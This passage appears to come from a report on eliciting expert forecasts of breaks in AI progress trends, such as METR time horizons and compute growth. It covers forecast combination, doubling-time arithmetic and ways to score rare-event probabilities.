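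Experts can look at a model's forecast and ignore it. Averaging their forecast with the model's afterwards avoids this problem. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining a simple model with a manager always beat either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, was 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two, which implies an increase from about 0.56 to 0.65. They suggest weighting the model and the manager equally.

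Averaging works best when one forecast is too high and the other too low, a situation called bracketing. In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, Franses and Legerstee (2011) found that the best weights moved closer to equal as bracketing became more common. A fixed weight also limits the damage from overconfident experts. Their earlier study, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), examined pharmaceutical sales forecasts from 35 countries. The experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight.

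The 50/50 rule doesn't specify which trend to combine with the experts' forecast, and for AI this choice can matter more than the weights. The expert panel's median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, while extending METR's trend from 2024 gives 10.9 hours. Equal weights give 6.1 hours if we average the numbers of doublings, which suits exponential growth better than averaging the hours. With METR's trend from 2019, which gives 3.7 hours, the combined forecast is only about 3.5 hours.

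Combining experts' forecasts with a model's also gains little if the experts have only looked at the same curve as the model. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* (Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues, 2015) studied forecasts of where new pop singles would enter the Top 100. People who forecast without a model did best with both past data and information about the context. But if their forecasts were to be combined with a model's, it was better to give them only the context.

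This suggests asking AI experts about chip orders, training methods and release plans without showing them the benchmark curve, and using a formula to estimate the trend. This inference is untested for AI, and most AI experts have already seen the curve.

### Asking for the break itself

A short set of questions can show whether an expert expects a break, which a single forecast value can't.

| Question | Basis for asking it about AI |
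|---|---|
| What is the doubling time now, and which data show it? | Inference from the different trends in METR's data |
| How likely is it to become at least twice as long, or at most half as long, by a stated date? | Inference from economists' recession probabilities |
| If it changes, what will the new doubling time be? | Inference from sales forecasting, where people estimated the size of temporary changes well |
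| What would cause the change, and what would we see first? | AI experts have answered similar questions, but without a test of accuracy |
| What will the value be at the end of the year? | Surveys of AI experts already ask this |

The answers to the first three questions imply an answer to the last one. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, so that it grows 8-fold in a year, and an expert sees a 20% chance that the doubling time will become eight months at a random point in the year. If *u* is the share of the year that passes before the break, then

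number of doublings = 3u + 1.5(1 − u)

The average of *u* is one half, so a year with a break averages 2.25 doublings. The overall average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 2.85 doublings, or about 7.2-fold growth. The median is still 8-fold, because the chance of no break is 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of a break | Average number of doublings | Growth at that average | Median growth |
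|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 8.0× | 8.0× |
| 20% | 2.85 | 7.2× | 8.0× |
| 60% | 2.55 | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| 80% | 2.40 | 5.3× | 5.4× |
| 100% | 2.25 | 4.8× | 4.8× |

Ordinary uncertainty about the trend lowers these medians a little. If the number of doublings also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median falls to about 7.4-fold when the chance of a break is 20%, and to about 6.4-fold when it is 50%.

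An expert whose median is far below 8-fold must think a break is more likely than not, have damped the trend, or have started from a slower trend. Even an expert who is certain that this kind of break will come should have a median above 4-fold. A median of 4-fold would fit a 75% chance that growth stops completely at a random point in the year. Few people who answer "4-fold" are likely to mean that, so an interviewer could show them what their answer implies and ask whether they want to change it.

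In the panel's forecast of METR's 80% horizon, for example, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon would reach 6 hours by then if it kept growing at the recent pace estimated by the UK AI Security Institute. If that pace were certain to halve at a random point before then, the median outcome would be about 4.2 hours. An expert who accepted the recent trend but predicted 3.4 hours would therefore have to expect an earlier or sharper slowdown.

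### Getting from a cause to a size

Experts may find it easier to forecast a cause than the size of the break that follows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that converts one into the other. It makes the growth rate of METR's time horizon proportional to the growth rate of the compute that a developer spends on research and training:

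future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

These are logarithmic growth rates. In the example above, compute growth would fall from fourfold a year to twofold, so compute would double once a year instead of twice, and a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it starts lower and so has more doublings left when the slowdown begins.

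The model depends on two relationships. The first is that a given percentage increase in training compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of language models whose members were trained in similar ways with different amounts of compute. They found a good fit over about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models did slightly worse than predicted. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

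The second assumption is that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, and not on the number or skill of researchers. Anyone who expects AI systems to take over much of the research has reason to doubt this, since those systems could keep progress going when compute growth slows. The model therefore can't settle whether a compute slowdown would slow AI, but experts can use it to identify which assumption they dispute.

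The event and its effect need separate questions, because a forecaster can be right about the event and wrong about its effect. The 2022 tournament team was wrong in this way when it drew the wrong conclusion from DeepMind's finding about model size. De Baets and Harvey, in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, classify external events by their own properties and by the kind of impact they have.

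### Tests with AI experts

To elicit judgements about causes on AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to draw simplified networks of forecasting questions that lead to a distant outcome (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The distant outcome was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, and the researchers identified four earlier events as the most informative signs of it.

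This shows that AI experts can break a large question into smaller ones with measurable answers, but it can't show that doing so makes their forecasts more accurate, because nobody will know the final answer for decades. The method should be easier to check for a break in benchmark scores or compute, where a year or two may be enough.

The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how a second expert can also reuse the structure of the first expert's network and enter their own probabilities. Two people who both forecast 5-fold growth might then find that one expects a power shortage and the other expects developers to run out of money.

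When several experts answer, the median of their final values can hide the fact that some of them expect a break. Suppose five experts put the chance of the break in the example at 5%, 5%, 10%, 70% and 70%. The first three each have a median of 8-fold growth, so the panel's median is also 8-fold, even though the average probability of a break is 32%. The median worked well across the 2022 tournament as a whole, but for a possible break it makes sense to publish the average probability and the spread as well.

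Experts should probably give these probabilities before they hear each other's. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have made several kinds of AI forecast with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after anonymous feedback from the group. Discussion can spread good information, but it seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts worse in the 2022 tournament. Recording the first answers would at least let an evaluator see whether discussion had helped.

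### Scores, base rates and ready explanations

Break probabilities are hard to score because breaks are rare. Suppose the true chance of a break is 20% a year, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 5%. The forecaster who said 5% gets the better score in every year without a break, which is four years in five on average. With the usual squared-error score, the expected lead of the forecaster who said 20% would be twice as large as its random variation only after more than 100 independent cases, far more than AI benchmarks provide.

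In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose two substitutes for questions that take too long to resolve, one of which is reciprocal scoring. The organisers split accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict another team's median forecast, so the organisers can score the answers within days. But forecasters can share a mistake. If everyone damps steep trends, the team that best predicts this damping wins. Karger and colleagues treat such scores as imperfect and want researchers to check them against real outcomes.

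Their other proposal is to score a group of early warning signs, each closely related to the distant outcome but not to the others. For a slowdown in training compute, these might include cancelled clusters, postponed chip orders and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Forecasters would then get several results a year instead of one per break. This proposal looks more promising for AI, because good scores would at least require some knowledge of current events in the industry.

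Experts also need a starting probability for a break, which depends on the past trends they count. METR's horizon data begin in 2019 and contain one well-supported change of pace, an acceleration in 2024, which gives a rate of about one in seven years (14% a year). The data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index begin in December 2021 and show the same change, which gives about one in five years (21% a year). Both rates rest on that single acceleration. Someone who counts only slowdowns finds none, but that isn't strong evidence that slowdowns are very rare, because even if the yearly chance were 20%, seven years would pass without one about a fifth of the time. There is no correct set of trends to count, so experts should say which one they used and how much their answer would change with another.

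Asking experts for a cause may just make them more confident in a number they had already chosen. People can find a reason for almost any number, as Fildes and Goodwin's sales managers and the teams in the 2022 tournament did.

An expert's proposed cause for a trend break is more useful if the expert also has to say what we would see, by when, and how large the effect would be. The nearest thing to a test of this on AI benchmarks is Steinhardt's itemised forecast of July 2022, which is too little evidence on its own.
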